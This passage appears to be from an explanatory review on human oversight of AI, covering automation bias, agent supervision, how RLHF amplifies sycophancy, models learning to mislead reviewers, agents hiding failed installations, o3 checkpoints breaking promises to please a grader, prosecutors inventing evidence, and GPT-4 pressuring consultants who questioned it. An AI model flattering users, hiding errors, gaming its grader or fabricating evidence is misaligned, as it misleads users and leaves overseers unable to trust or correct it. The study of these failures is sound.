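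Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. This strategy can work surprisingly well. If a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions and the model is right on 70% of the rest, together they score 82%, without the person having to judge any arguments. But once the model can correctly answer every question the person can, the person adds nothing, so the strategy fails just when oversight becomes hardest.

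The reanalysis is inconclusive. Harder questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, which would produce the same pattern even if the questioning helped. The pattern was also absent from another part of the data, where people had five minutes to answer questions about a long story. Few of them could have known the answers beforehand, yet people using the model still did better than the model alone.

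Recchia's team then recruited 192 people online and tested them on questions that most could not answer from memory. Each person got four questions, each with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants guessed, chatted with GPT-3.5 and answered again. They scored about 55% on their own and 71% after the chat. They would have scored 75% by copying the answers the model gave when the researchers asked it directly.

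*Confirmation bias* (2025), the longer version of the paper by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, reports that half the participants first read model-written arguments for both possible answers. This group scored 73%, statistically indistinguishable from the model's 75%, while the others scored 69%, clearly below it. When the model's answer was wrong, people who had read both arguments were right significantly more often than those who had not. The researchers found no matching loss of accuracy when the model was right.

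That is the most hopeful finding in the paper, but the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance, and the two groups' overall results did not differ significantly. The people who read both arguments also gave less accurate probabilities, because they were less confident in the model and it was usually right.

The conversations show how people caught errors. In 72 cases, a participant answered correctly although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model gave the right answer during the chat. In 40, the participant got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several questions, or both. Participants could not rely on contradictions to catch errors if a model was wrong but consistent.

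The main experiment gave reviewers much better conditions. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in Britain, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For every question they:

1. stated how likely they thought each answer was;
2. read GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimate;
3. spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using other AI tools, and gave a final estimate.

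Half of them also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up to test its answer. The suggestions did not help. The group with them got 73% of the questions right and the group without them 74%, while GPT-4 had answered 75% correctly. Experts judged that only 39% of the suggestions for the wrongly answered questions were likely to point a layperson towards the truth.

More worryingly, on the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, participants became more confident in its answers after reading them, and more confident again after researching them. Confidence rose after research even among participants who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Some of them explained that they had found nothing that contradicted the AI and had taken this as confirmation.

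A fruitless search for errors is evidence that an answer is right, but that does not explain why research would raise people's average confidence in wrong answers. Suppose a search turns up a contradiction for 40% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. A reviewer who starts out 75% confident in an answer should rise to about 83% if she finds no contradiction and fall to about 27% if she finds one. Averaged over the wrong answers, her confidence should drop from 75% to about 60%. If average confidence in wrong answers rises instead, people are missing the contrary evidence or giving it too little weight.

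Participants moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, so the research did help them pick up some signs of error. Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested only simple methods, with non-experts, on two-choice questions.

Ten people who did the same research without any AI answer scored 73% as a group, but their individual scores varied widely. Two scored 89.6% and 87.5%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, and two scored 50% and 58.3%. The scores of the 106 clustered much more tightly around the score they would have reached by accepting every AI answer. Ten people are too few for firm conclusions, but the contrast fits the idea that seeing the answer first holds back good researchers and helps poor ones. Reviewers who decide before they see the AI's answer would avoid this.

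### Training, expertise and stakes

Article 14 of the AI Act calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gives some reason to doubt that awareness helps. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

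Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Only half of the second group's recommendations contained errors, so if that group did as well as the first on the other cases, it must have scored about 28 points lower on the misleading ones. Training did not prevent physicians from being misled, but the trial had no untrained group, as Sánchez points out, so it does not show whether training reduced the effect.

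Warnings about particular cases may help more. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, which again gave bad advice on three. Some of them also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other language models. Physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't. They may have thought harder when the light was red, or they may have deferred to the light. The overall score doesn't show which, and if they deferred, reviewers would be only as good as the models behind the light.

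There is also substantial evidence against a strong, universal automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared nine studies that found the bias with four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers for tasks they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did realistic work from their own field, and all four studies that found no bias were of this kind. Much of the apparent bias may come from people who have little reason to check the machine's output.

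This is reassuring about radiologists with real patients. It is less so about raters in AI training if they work quickly, for pay, through comparisons on unfamiliar subjects, because their situation then resembles that of the online workers.

Kahn and colleagues found another group that deferred less. They tested 236 US Army cadets at West Point, who had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then made a recommendation, which was sometimes wrong, and the cadets could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries, who had taken the same test in 2022.

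On the easier tasks with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 3.9% of trials, and members of the public did so in 9.0%. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. For wrong advice alone, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that testing was still under way, while the public made no such distinction.

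The researchers suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but they did not vary either. The cadets took the test three years later than the public and were better at recognising aircraft, though the adjusted analysis accounted for skill. The test could reveal only errors of commission, so it cannot show whether cadets would notice something the AI had failed to flag.

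The cadets were no better than the public at accepting good advice. They kept their original answer after a correct recommendation in 44.4% of trials, compared with 45.1% for the public. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, but the measure appears to include people whose first answer already agreed with the AI, so it probably overstates how often people rejected good advice.

A trial that Sánchez reviews is a clearer example of too little deference. Fifty physicians diagnosed complex written cases with or without GPT-4. Those with it scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. By contrast, in a Swedish breast screening trial of more than 100,000 women, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and reduced the reading workload by 44%.

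Sánchez suggests that the difference is how hard the output is to check. A radiologist can look at the spot the software marked. Checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as making one, so a physician can't easily tell when to accept it. This explanation is untested, but it would also explain why Recchia's participants struggled with questions about contract law. On this view, automation bias is less a fixed trait of overseers than a result of giving them outputs they can't easily check. Reviewers of advanced AI systems will receive more and more of these outputs.

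### Supervising agents

AI agents make checking even harder. An agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a file system or a payment service. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that current ways of building and using agents weaken the abilities their human supervisors need. Their position paper draws on earlier research and users' reports and includes no new experiment.

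The most immediate difficulty is how much there is to read. While a chatbot's reviewer reads one answer, someone supervising an agent may have to follow its plan, its written reasoning, the tools it chooses, the instructions it gives them and the results, all of which it produces faster than she can read. She is often also the user, trying to get her own work done while judging whether each step is safe. The agent's reports may not help much, because agents sometimes misstate what a tool returned or give accounts that conceal failures.

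Many agents ask for permission before they act. Suppose one asks 200 times a day and one request in 1,000 is dangerous. The user then sees a dangerous request about once every five working days. Spending 30 seconds on each request would take her 100 minutes a day. Mitchell and colleagues call the likely outcome "approval fatigue", in which people keep approving requests but stop paying close attention to them. The records would still show that a person had authorised every step.

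Experienced people develop shortcuts too. Software developers who supervise coding agents may treat the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes automated tests. These habits save a lot of time and usually cause no harm. Automation bias develops in the same way with simpler machines. These shortcuts fail when the agent departs from its plan or when the tests do not cover the fault.

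Loss of skill develops more slowly. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared she is when she has to step in. Mitchell and colleagues think this applies to agents, though they describe the evidence as still emerging. They also worry that people who learn a task with an agent from the start may never acquire the expertise needed to supervise it.

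The most direct evidence of skill loss comes from a medical study that Sánchez discusses. Four Polish centres introduced AI that helps doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. In the three months before the AI was introduced, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, the figure was 22.4% for examinations done without the AI. The study was not randomised, so a change in the mix of patients could account for some of the drop, and it doesn't show whether the loss would last.

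Mitchell and colleagues call for developers to make agents pause at important decisions and to design displays that help supervisors regain their understanding of the situation. They argue that organisations should teach supervisors to recognise fatigue, rotate them between duties and preserve their skill in the underlying work. These measures can conflict. Rotation gives a tired supervisor a rest, but her replacement takes over a long task without having seen the agent's earlier steps, and may have little to rely on except the agent's own summary.

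## How training on human approval exploits raters' errors

A reviewer can come to defer even to a machine that never changes. RLHF also trains the model toward responses that raters approve of. If raters regularly make the same mistake, the model can learn to produce the responses they wrongly favor, even if the bias behind the mistake is small.

### From a slight preference to a strong habit

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the mathematics. They begin with the model as it is before this stage of training. RLHF then looks for answer probabilities that earn high scores from the reward model but stay close to the original ones. At the exact optimum, each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score:

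new probability = old probability × e^(β × score) / Z

Here β is the strength of the training pressure, and Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If β is 0, the probabilities don't change.

Suppose the patient tells the adviser she is sure that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin. Before RLHF, 30% of the adviser's answers agree with her and 70% correct her. The reward model scores every agreeing answer 1.2 and every correction 1.0. At β = 5, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(5 × 0.2), or about 2.7, and the share of agreeing answers rises to about 54%. At β = 20, it multiplies the odds by about 55, and the share rises to about 96%.

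Developers commonly fit reward models with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the gap between two answers' scores equals the log-odds that a rater prefers one to the other. A gap of 0.2 therefore means that raters choose the agreeing answer in only 55% of comparisons. An auditor could easily mistake that rate for impartiality, but it is enough to turn an adviser that usually corrects the patient into one that hardly ever does.

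Developers can get a similar effect without further training by having the model write several answers and showing the user the highest-scoring one. With the scores above and eight answers, the patient would get an agreeing answer whenever at least one of the eight agreed, about 94% of the time.

The general result concerns covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. Shapira and colleagues prove that RLHF changes the average amount of any behaviour by the covariance, across the original model's answers, between that behaviour and the exponential factor:

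change in behaviour = Cov(behaviour, e^(β × score)) / Z

Training therefore increases sycophancy if answers that agree with a user's mistake are over-represented among the highest-scoring answers, and reduces it if answers that correct the mistake are. When optimization is weak, the effect depends on which kind of answer scores higher on average. When it is strong, the very highest scores matter most, so a few exceptionally appealing wrong answers can increase sycophancy even if corrections score better on average.

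A model that almost never agrees with an error gives training little to amplify. If only 1% of the adviser's original answers agreed with the patient, training would raise that share to about 2.7% at β = 5. At β = 20 the share would still reach about 36%, so starting with a knowledgeable model protects only partially.

The gap in scores comes from the raters' choices. Comparisons between two agreeing answers, or between two corrections, reveal nothing about whether raters favour agreement, so Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, which contain one of each. For every mixed pair they take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, and then they average:

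mixed-pair bias = average of log [P(raters prefer agreement) / P(raters prefer correction)]

If this number is positive and the reward model can reproduce the raters' choices exactly, agreeing answers get higher scores on average. If the model can only approximate those choices, the bias must outweigh the approximation error.

An average of log-odds can differ from a majority vote. Suppose raters compare ten pairs of responses, each with one response that agrees and one that corrects, and they prefer agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs and 1% of the time in the tenth. Raters choose agreement about 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds of choosing agreement is about −0.09, so the reward model would slightly favour correction. In principle, a few comparisons that nearly every rater gets right can offset a mild preference for agreement elsewhere.

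The researchers tested how often real reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken belief, such as a tentative suggestion of the wrong answer, to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The answers that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score in roughly 30–40% of prompts.

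The researchers also had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where scores tended to favour agreement and decreased on the others. On most of these prompts, choosing the highest-scoring answer favoured the truth.

The proposed remedy is a penalty on agreement. Training subtracts a fixed amount from the score of any answer that endorses a user's false belief. The amount is just large enough to stop agreement from rising above its original level:

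penalty = (1/β) × log(average exponential factor of agreeing answers / average exponential factor of corrections)

If the result is negative, no penalty is needed. In the ibuprofen example the penalty is 0.2, which would keep agreement at 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the ways to prevent an increase in agreement, this penalty departs least from the model that ordinary RLHF would produce. They did not train a model with it. The penalty also requires something that can tell when the user is wrong and when an answer agrees with her. If people supply those labels, their mistakes can re-enter the training.

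### How much raters like agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analysed raters' comparisons of answers in Anthropic's dataset for training helpful assistants. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer raters preferred. Raters also tended to prefer truthful answers.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) narrow this account considerably in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They point out that agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy. They took three collections of human choices between two answers and used a language model to grade how far each answer validated the user's claim and whether the claim deserved it. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more validating answer than the less validating one.

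| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is a preference for agreeing with people who are right. The large exception is Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers to their own questions. Visitors there strongly favoured answers that took their side in moral and personal matters when they were wrong. This preference was weak in Anthropic's data, where paid raters chose as if they had written the request.

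This pattern fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues, who expect more sycophancy when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers. A rater may like a sycophantic answer because it is kind to the user, or because she shares the user's misconception and thinks the answer is correct. A rater who is also the user certainly shares the misconception. But the pattern is only weak support for the conjecture, because the datasets differ in many other ways, including their instructions and the models that people compared.

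Even the modest averages leave some cause for concern. In the Anthropic pairs where one answer was more validating than the other, raters chose the more validating one about 59% of the time, compared with 55% in the ibuprofen example. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that a model could learn from mostly valid claims that agreement earns reward, and then agree with invalid ones too. They did not test this by training models on the data.

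Collecting more ratings will not necessarily cancel the errors. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often make up a preference on the spot from cues in the question. In two datasets, they found that raters' inconsistency systematically leaned in particular directions. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) examines whether raters notice when someone secretly swaps their choices.

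Written criteria can introduce the same bias. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model for a rubric that rewards "social harmony", the rubric favoured avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then selected 20 such values as likely to encourage sycophancy and trained a small model on rubrics for them, using an AI judge. The resulting models agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% when the rubrics emphasised the opposite values. The difference was small but grew throughout training.

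### Whether the trained model fools people

When a model exploits its reward model, a person might still see at once that something is wrong with its outputs. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by asking people to review a model's outputs from before and after RLHF.

For a reading task called QuALITY, 35 experienced readers saw a long passage, a question about it, two possible answers and the model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For a programming benchmark called APPS, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody told them which version of the model they were reviewing.

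The researchers ran RLHF on the reading task with two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human verdicts to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed two easy tests. This imitated the reviewers, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

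| Task | What training rewarded | False approval rate before RLHF | False approval rate after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Predicted general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training raised the false approval rate by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY with the specialised reward model and by 18.3 points on APPS, but barely increased the share of correct outputs. If the programming reviewers approved 90% of correct programs both before and after training, they would have gone from being 3.0 times as likely to approve a correct program as an incorrect one to 1.9 times as likely.

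The reviewers were still making an effort. The readers used the full three minutes in both conditions. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests for them.

Wen and colleagues read the outputs and the reviewers' comments to see what had changed. Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves, and its invented evidence could be irrelevant. Afterwards it argued consistently and invented more plausible evidence, including statistics that one reviewer cited as a reason to agree. Its faulty programs were also harder to read, so reviewers relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program failed the reviewer's first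 test but passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests.

When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often. The flaws in the reward therefore seem to matter more than the use of reinforcement learning.

They also tried to detect the problem with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. Earlier researchers had used probes to identify faulty code almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to write it in response to a hidden trigger. On the RLHF-trained model, the probe did little better than chance. A model that has learned a persuasive style from its reward may have no internal sign of sabotage for a probe to detect.

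### The dispute over the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that optimising for approval can create incentives to mislead. They doubt that the original paper's experiment shows how often ordinary RLHF has this effect, because they found serious problems in its code.

On the reading task, the reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. It therefore could not check which answer was correct and could reward only arguments that sounded right. The model in training received a story, but the code cut it so short that about 86–88% of the shortened versions lacked the information needed to answer the question. Since the model usually could not work out the correct answer, it could raise its score only by making its arguments more convincing.

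Chandna and colleagues repaired the version that used general preferences. They gave both models the whole story, switched to a newer language model that could handle longer text, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose above 70% during training, compared with about 50%, the level expected from guessing, in the original set-up. When they ran the newer model with the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising scores and falling accuracy did not recur. The original result therefore seems to have depended on the model or prompt as well as on the missing text.

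They did not rerun the human study or fix the other reading experiment. In the programming experiment, they found that the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect there.

The original researchers replied that the flawed reward was part of the design. They withheld the story from the reward model to simulate real raters, who don't have time to check every answer against a long article. They had never prompted the model to deceive or explicitly rewarded it for doing so, and they noted that popular training software often shortens text. They conceded that people could disagree about where unintended deception begins.

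The reply defends the experiment as a study of bad supervision, which is narrower than a study of standard practice. A developer who could fit the story into the reward model would do so, and the repaired run suggests that training would then improve accuracy. The reading results are therefore a poor guide to how often RLHF makes models misleading. Nobody has found a fault in the human measurements, however, so they still stand. Reviewers had three minutes with the full passage and still approved many more wrong answers after training. Optimising against a reward model without access to the story produced arguments that also persuaded people who had the passage. The programming result is more reliable than the reading results, though there is some doubt about its size.

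### Raters who lack facts and raters who misjudge them

The reward model in the reading experiment was an extreme case of the uninformed reviewer, who lacks the facts she needs. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) isolate that problem by assuming a rater whose judgment is otherwise good. She forms a belief about what the AI system did from the part she can observe, and tends to prefer whatever is better on average given that belief. If she could observe everything, RLHF with unlimited data would recover what she wants.

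In the simplest example, an AI agent installs software and the rater sees only a log. A successful installation always appears in the log, and a failed one produces an error message unless the agent has added a command that hides errors. If the log shows neither, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure.

Suppose she values a visible failure at −5, a skipped installation at 0 and a hidden failure at −10, because she will waste hours finding out what went wrong. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that a silent log conceals a failure, a silent log is worth −1 to her on average. She prefers that to an honest error message, so RLHF trains the agent to hide its errors, which is the worst outcome for her. Hiding a failure stops being rewarded only when she thinks the chance is above 50%.

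Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which the agent's behaviour leads the rater to overestimate its work. A more suspicious rater can produce the opposite fault, overjustification, in which the agent sacrifices real value to avoid looking worse than it is. To prove that it did the job, it might fill the log with detail the rater doesn't want.

They prove that when what the rater sees depends only on what happened and not on chance, training for appearances produces at least one of these faults, unless a policy that looks best is also the best. The difference between how good a policy looks on average and how good it is equals the rater's average overestimate minus her average underestimate. That difference is larger for the best-looking policy than for the truly best one, so her average overestimate must be larger for the best-looking policy, her average underestimate must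 be smaller, or both.

A developer who knew exactly what the rater believed could correct for some of this. In four small simulations where ordinary RLHF failed, taking the rater's beliefs into account led to the best policy in three, one of them by luck. But a developer can't learn from any number of ratings how she would value differences between outcomes that look identical to her. If an installation succeeds, she can't tell whether the agent had been prepared to hide errors, so the developer can't learn from her ratings how much she would mind if it had.

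Showing this rater the full log would help her, but more facts would do little for the misled reviewer, who approved the warfarin reply with the drug table open. An organisation can separate the two problems by giving raters the missing facts and measuring the false approval rate again. Any false approvals that remain are a problem of judgment or effort. Participants in Recchia's study became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after researching them, which suggests that many false approvals may remain.

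### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest case outside the laboratory is an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

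OpenAI's GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believed that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the model's "overly supportive but disingenuous" answers to too much focus on short-term feedback.

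The company had several chances to catch the problem. Its automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style, and did not explicitly report sycophancy, although staff had discussed that risk before.

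OpenAI then released the model despite a few experts' unease, because users in the trial had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

When a company trains a model on a user's thumbs-up, that user becomes an overseer. The answer is also aimed at her, so any weakness it exploits is one the overseer has. The user trial could not correct for this, because it also measured whether users liked the model. The expert testers were in a better position, and some of them noticed something. OpenAI has since said that it will add tests for sycophancy and block a release over behaviour problems even when user metrics look good.

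OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish measurements of how much each change contributed. It also suspected that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the problem worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found support for a related effect in 14 models, including GPT-4o. Placing a short profile of the user directly before a question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average.

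### Learning what the judge rewards

Besides learning particular habits that raters like, a model could learn a general tendency to work out what its grader rewards and do it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. It is hard to observe because a reward-seeking model and one that does what its developers intend behave identically when the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

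Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI created a conflict between what the grader rewards and what OpenAI's leadership wants. They took checkpoints (versions saved at different stages) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each checkpoint on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another copy on documents stating the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete the task only by breaking that promise.

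| Checkpoint | Broken promises when the grader was said to reward finishing the task | Broken promises when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents. It became mostly honest when the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty, but hardly changed when they said only that the company's leadership wanted it. Later checkpoints also followed the grader's supposed preference more strongly in trivial matters, such as whether to write code with single or double quotation marks. This increase held on average across 14 sets of coding tasks, while behavior in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less.

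The grader in the documents was an automated scoring program, and these checkpoints were not the o3 that OpenAI released. The experiment therefore can't show that models learn to cater to human raters in this way. If they did, good behaviour during review would be weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, because such a model would do honest work for raters who could recognise it and adapt to other raters' mistakes.

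Developers may also train a model explicitly to persuade, for example as a sales or negotiating agent. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to act as prosecutors in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The prosecutor had three turns to convince a juror, played by another AI model, using a fixed list of evidence. Its reward depended almost entirely on how much the juror's belief in the defendant's guilt rose. Because the list was fixed, the researchers could identify evidence the prosecutor had made up.

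Against a stubborn juror who initially put the chance of guilt at 10%, the models invented about one claim per game before training and more than six afterwards. Their effect on the juror's belief grew from 49 to 86 percentage points for one model and from 37 to 86 for another. After training, the models also invented more claims when selling a house or giving nutrition advice, tasks they had not been trained on.

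The reward did not distinguish dishonesty from logical argument. Both went with larger changes in belief, and training increased whatever worked. The prosecutor used false information in nearly every game after training with a stubborn juror, compared with 73% of games after training with a neutral one. Scepticism alone may therefore be a poor defence when the judge's verdicts train the model. The juror was not a person, so the experiment does not measure how well the false information would work on human reviewers, but Costello's experiments show that false arguments can change people's beliefs about as much as true ones.

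Wei and colleagues tried several remedies. Explaining to the model which strategies were acceptable helped at first, but the effect wore off as training continued. Teaching it to recognise invented claims made it almost perfect at the task, but it used about as many dishonest or coercive strategies as before. Penalising those strategies directly cut their number by more than half. Coercion fell further than false and distorted claims, and the penalised models gained much less persuasive power from training.

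## Persuasion during review, and influence that reviewers do not notice

The simulated prosecutors in Wei's experiment had three turns to persuade a juror. A reviewer who questions an AI system about its answer gives it more turns to persuade her. Suppose the reviewer of the warfarin reply is uneasy and asks the AI adviser about bleeding. Its reply contains an apology for leaving that out, a distinction between short and long courses, two percentages and a compliment on her caution. She now has more text supporting the wrong answer than before she asked, all of it from the system she is checking.

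Automation bias might have led the reviewer to approve the reply without asking anything. She asked questions instead, as a careful reviewer should, and this gave the AI another way to persuade her.

### When consultants challenged GPT-4

Steven Randazzo and colleagues describe this pattern in *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a study of staff at Boston Consulting Group. As Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, the researchers followed 72 consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's output. The task was to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged every exchange, 4,339 prompts in all, and sorted the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies under three headings from classical rhetoric:

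- Appeals to credibility included apologies that treated errors as minor, conspicuous calculations, and suggestions that the user had failed to supply the data.
- Appeals to logic included precise-looking figures and comparisons that supported the original conclusion, sometimes on weak grounds.
- Appeals to emotion included praise for the consultant's assessment, echoes of the consultant's own wording, and a "we" that presented the exchange as a partnership.

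The replies escalated as the consultants kept pushing:

1. GPT-4 restated its recommendation more forcefully and added a flood of supporting statistics.
2. It then apologised, flattered the consultant and gave assurances of its effort and openness, without changing its conclusion.
3. If the questions continued, it drew on a wider mix of tactics, with more claims to credibility, more argument and more rapport.

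MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* notes that users had not asked for much of the added data, which could overwhelm them and lead them to override their expert judgment.

Other accounts give a larger sample. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, refers to 244 consultants, so the 72 are probably those who challenged the model. Skills4Good AI, a company that sells training in AI use, reports 132 validation attempts. If that is right, and each of the 72 made at least one attempt, at most 30 could have made three or more. The evidence for the later stages of the escalation would then come from a minority of the consultants, unless single attempts often spanned several messages.

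### Rhetoric and changed decisions

The researchers counted tactics in GPT-4's replies, but Walsh gives no figure for how many consultants dropped a sound objection because of them. Randazzo believes that users end up persuaded or "simply beaten down enough" to accept the output. MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* reports on research involving one of the same authors, in which skilled workers who used generative AI on a task beyond its abilities did 19 percentage points worse on average. That figure compares work done with and without AI, so deference could explain it as well as persuasion under questioning could.

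The study also used one fictitious case and a model from 2023. Downes (2026), who writes about learning and technology, doubts that the case has a correct answer, and says a business student might also defend a recommendation against a professor. This is a reasonable objection, because a system that is right ought to defend its answer. But oversight suffers if the system defends wrong answers almost as readily as right ones. Suppose a model defends 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, and a reviewer thinks an answer is 80% likely to be right. After the model defends it, she should be about 81% confident, but several paragraphs of new statistics will probably raise her confidence by more than one percentage point.

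It is hard to predict how newer models will behave. They might concede errors more readily, or they might defend them better, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that current systems out-persuade human experts in conversation. Some models have the opposite fault of giving in to misinformed objections, according to research on seven models described in the University of Arizona's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument*. A model that gives in to everyone is no easier to check, because its concession shows only that someone objected.

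It is also unclear how often persuasion during review matters in ordinary work. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the strong effects found in experiments have not appeared in the real world, but he mainly discusses public persuasion, such as election campaigns. Inside an organisation, persuasion could be common without leaving a trace, because a reviewer whom the system talked out of an objection records the same approval as one who never had one.

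Kellogg, Randazzo and their co-authors advise people to check facts outside the chat and to ask the model for neutral, academic answers. Someone checking the warfarin reply would then open a drug table instead of asking the adviser again. Checking outside the chat prevents the model from persuading the reviewer during the check, but it does not guarantee a good check. Recchia's freelancers did their research outside any chat and still grew more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. Kellogg, Randazzo and their co-authors also want organisations to train employees to recognise persuasive tactics, which will help most if people can tell when a tactic is working on them.

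### Reasons for choices people did not make

Psychologists have doubted for decades that people have such insight. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned its position. They cited differences in quality that did not exist.

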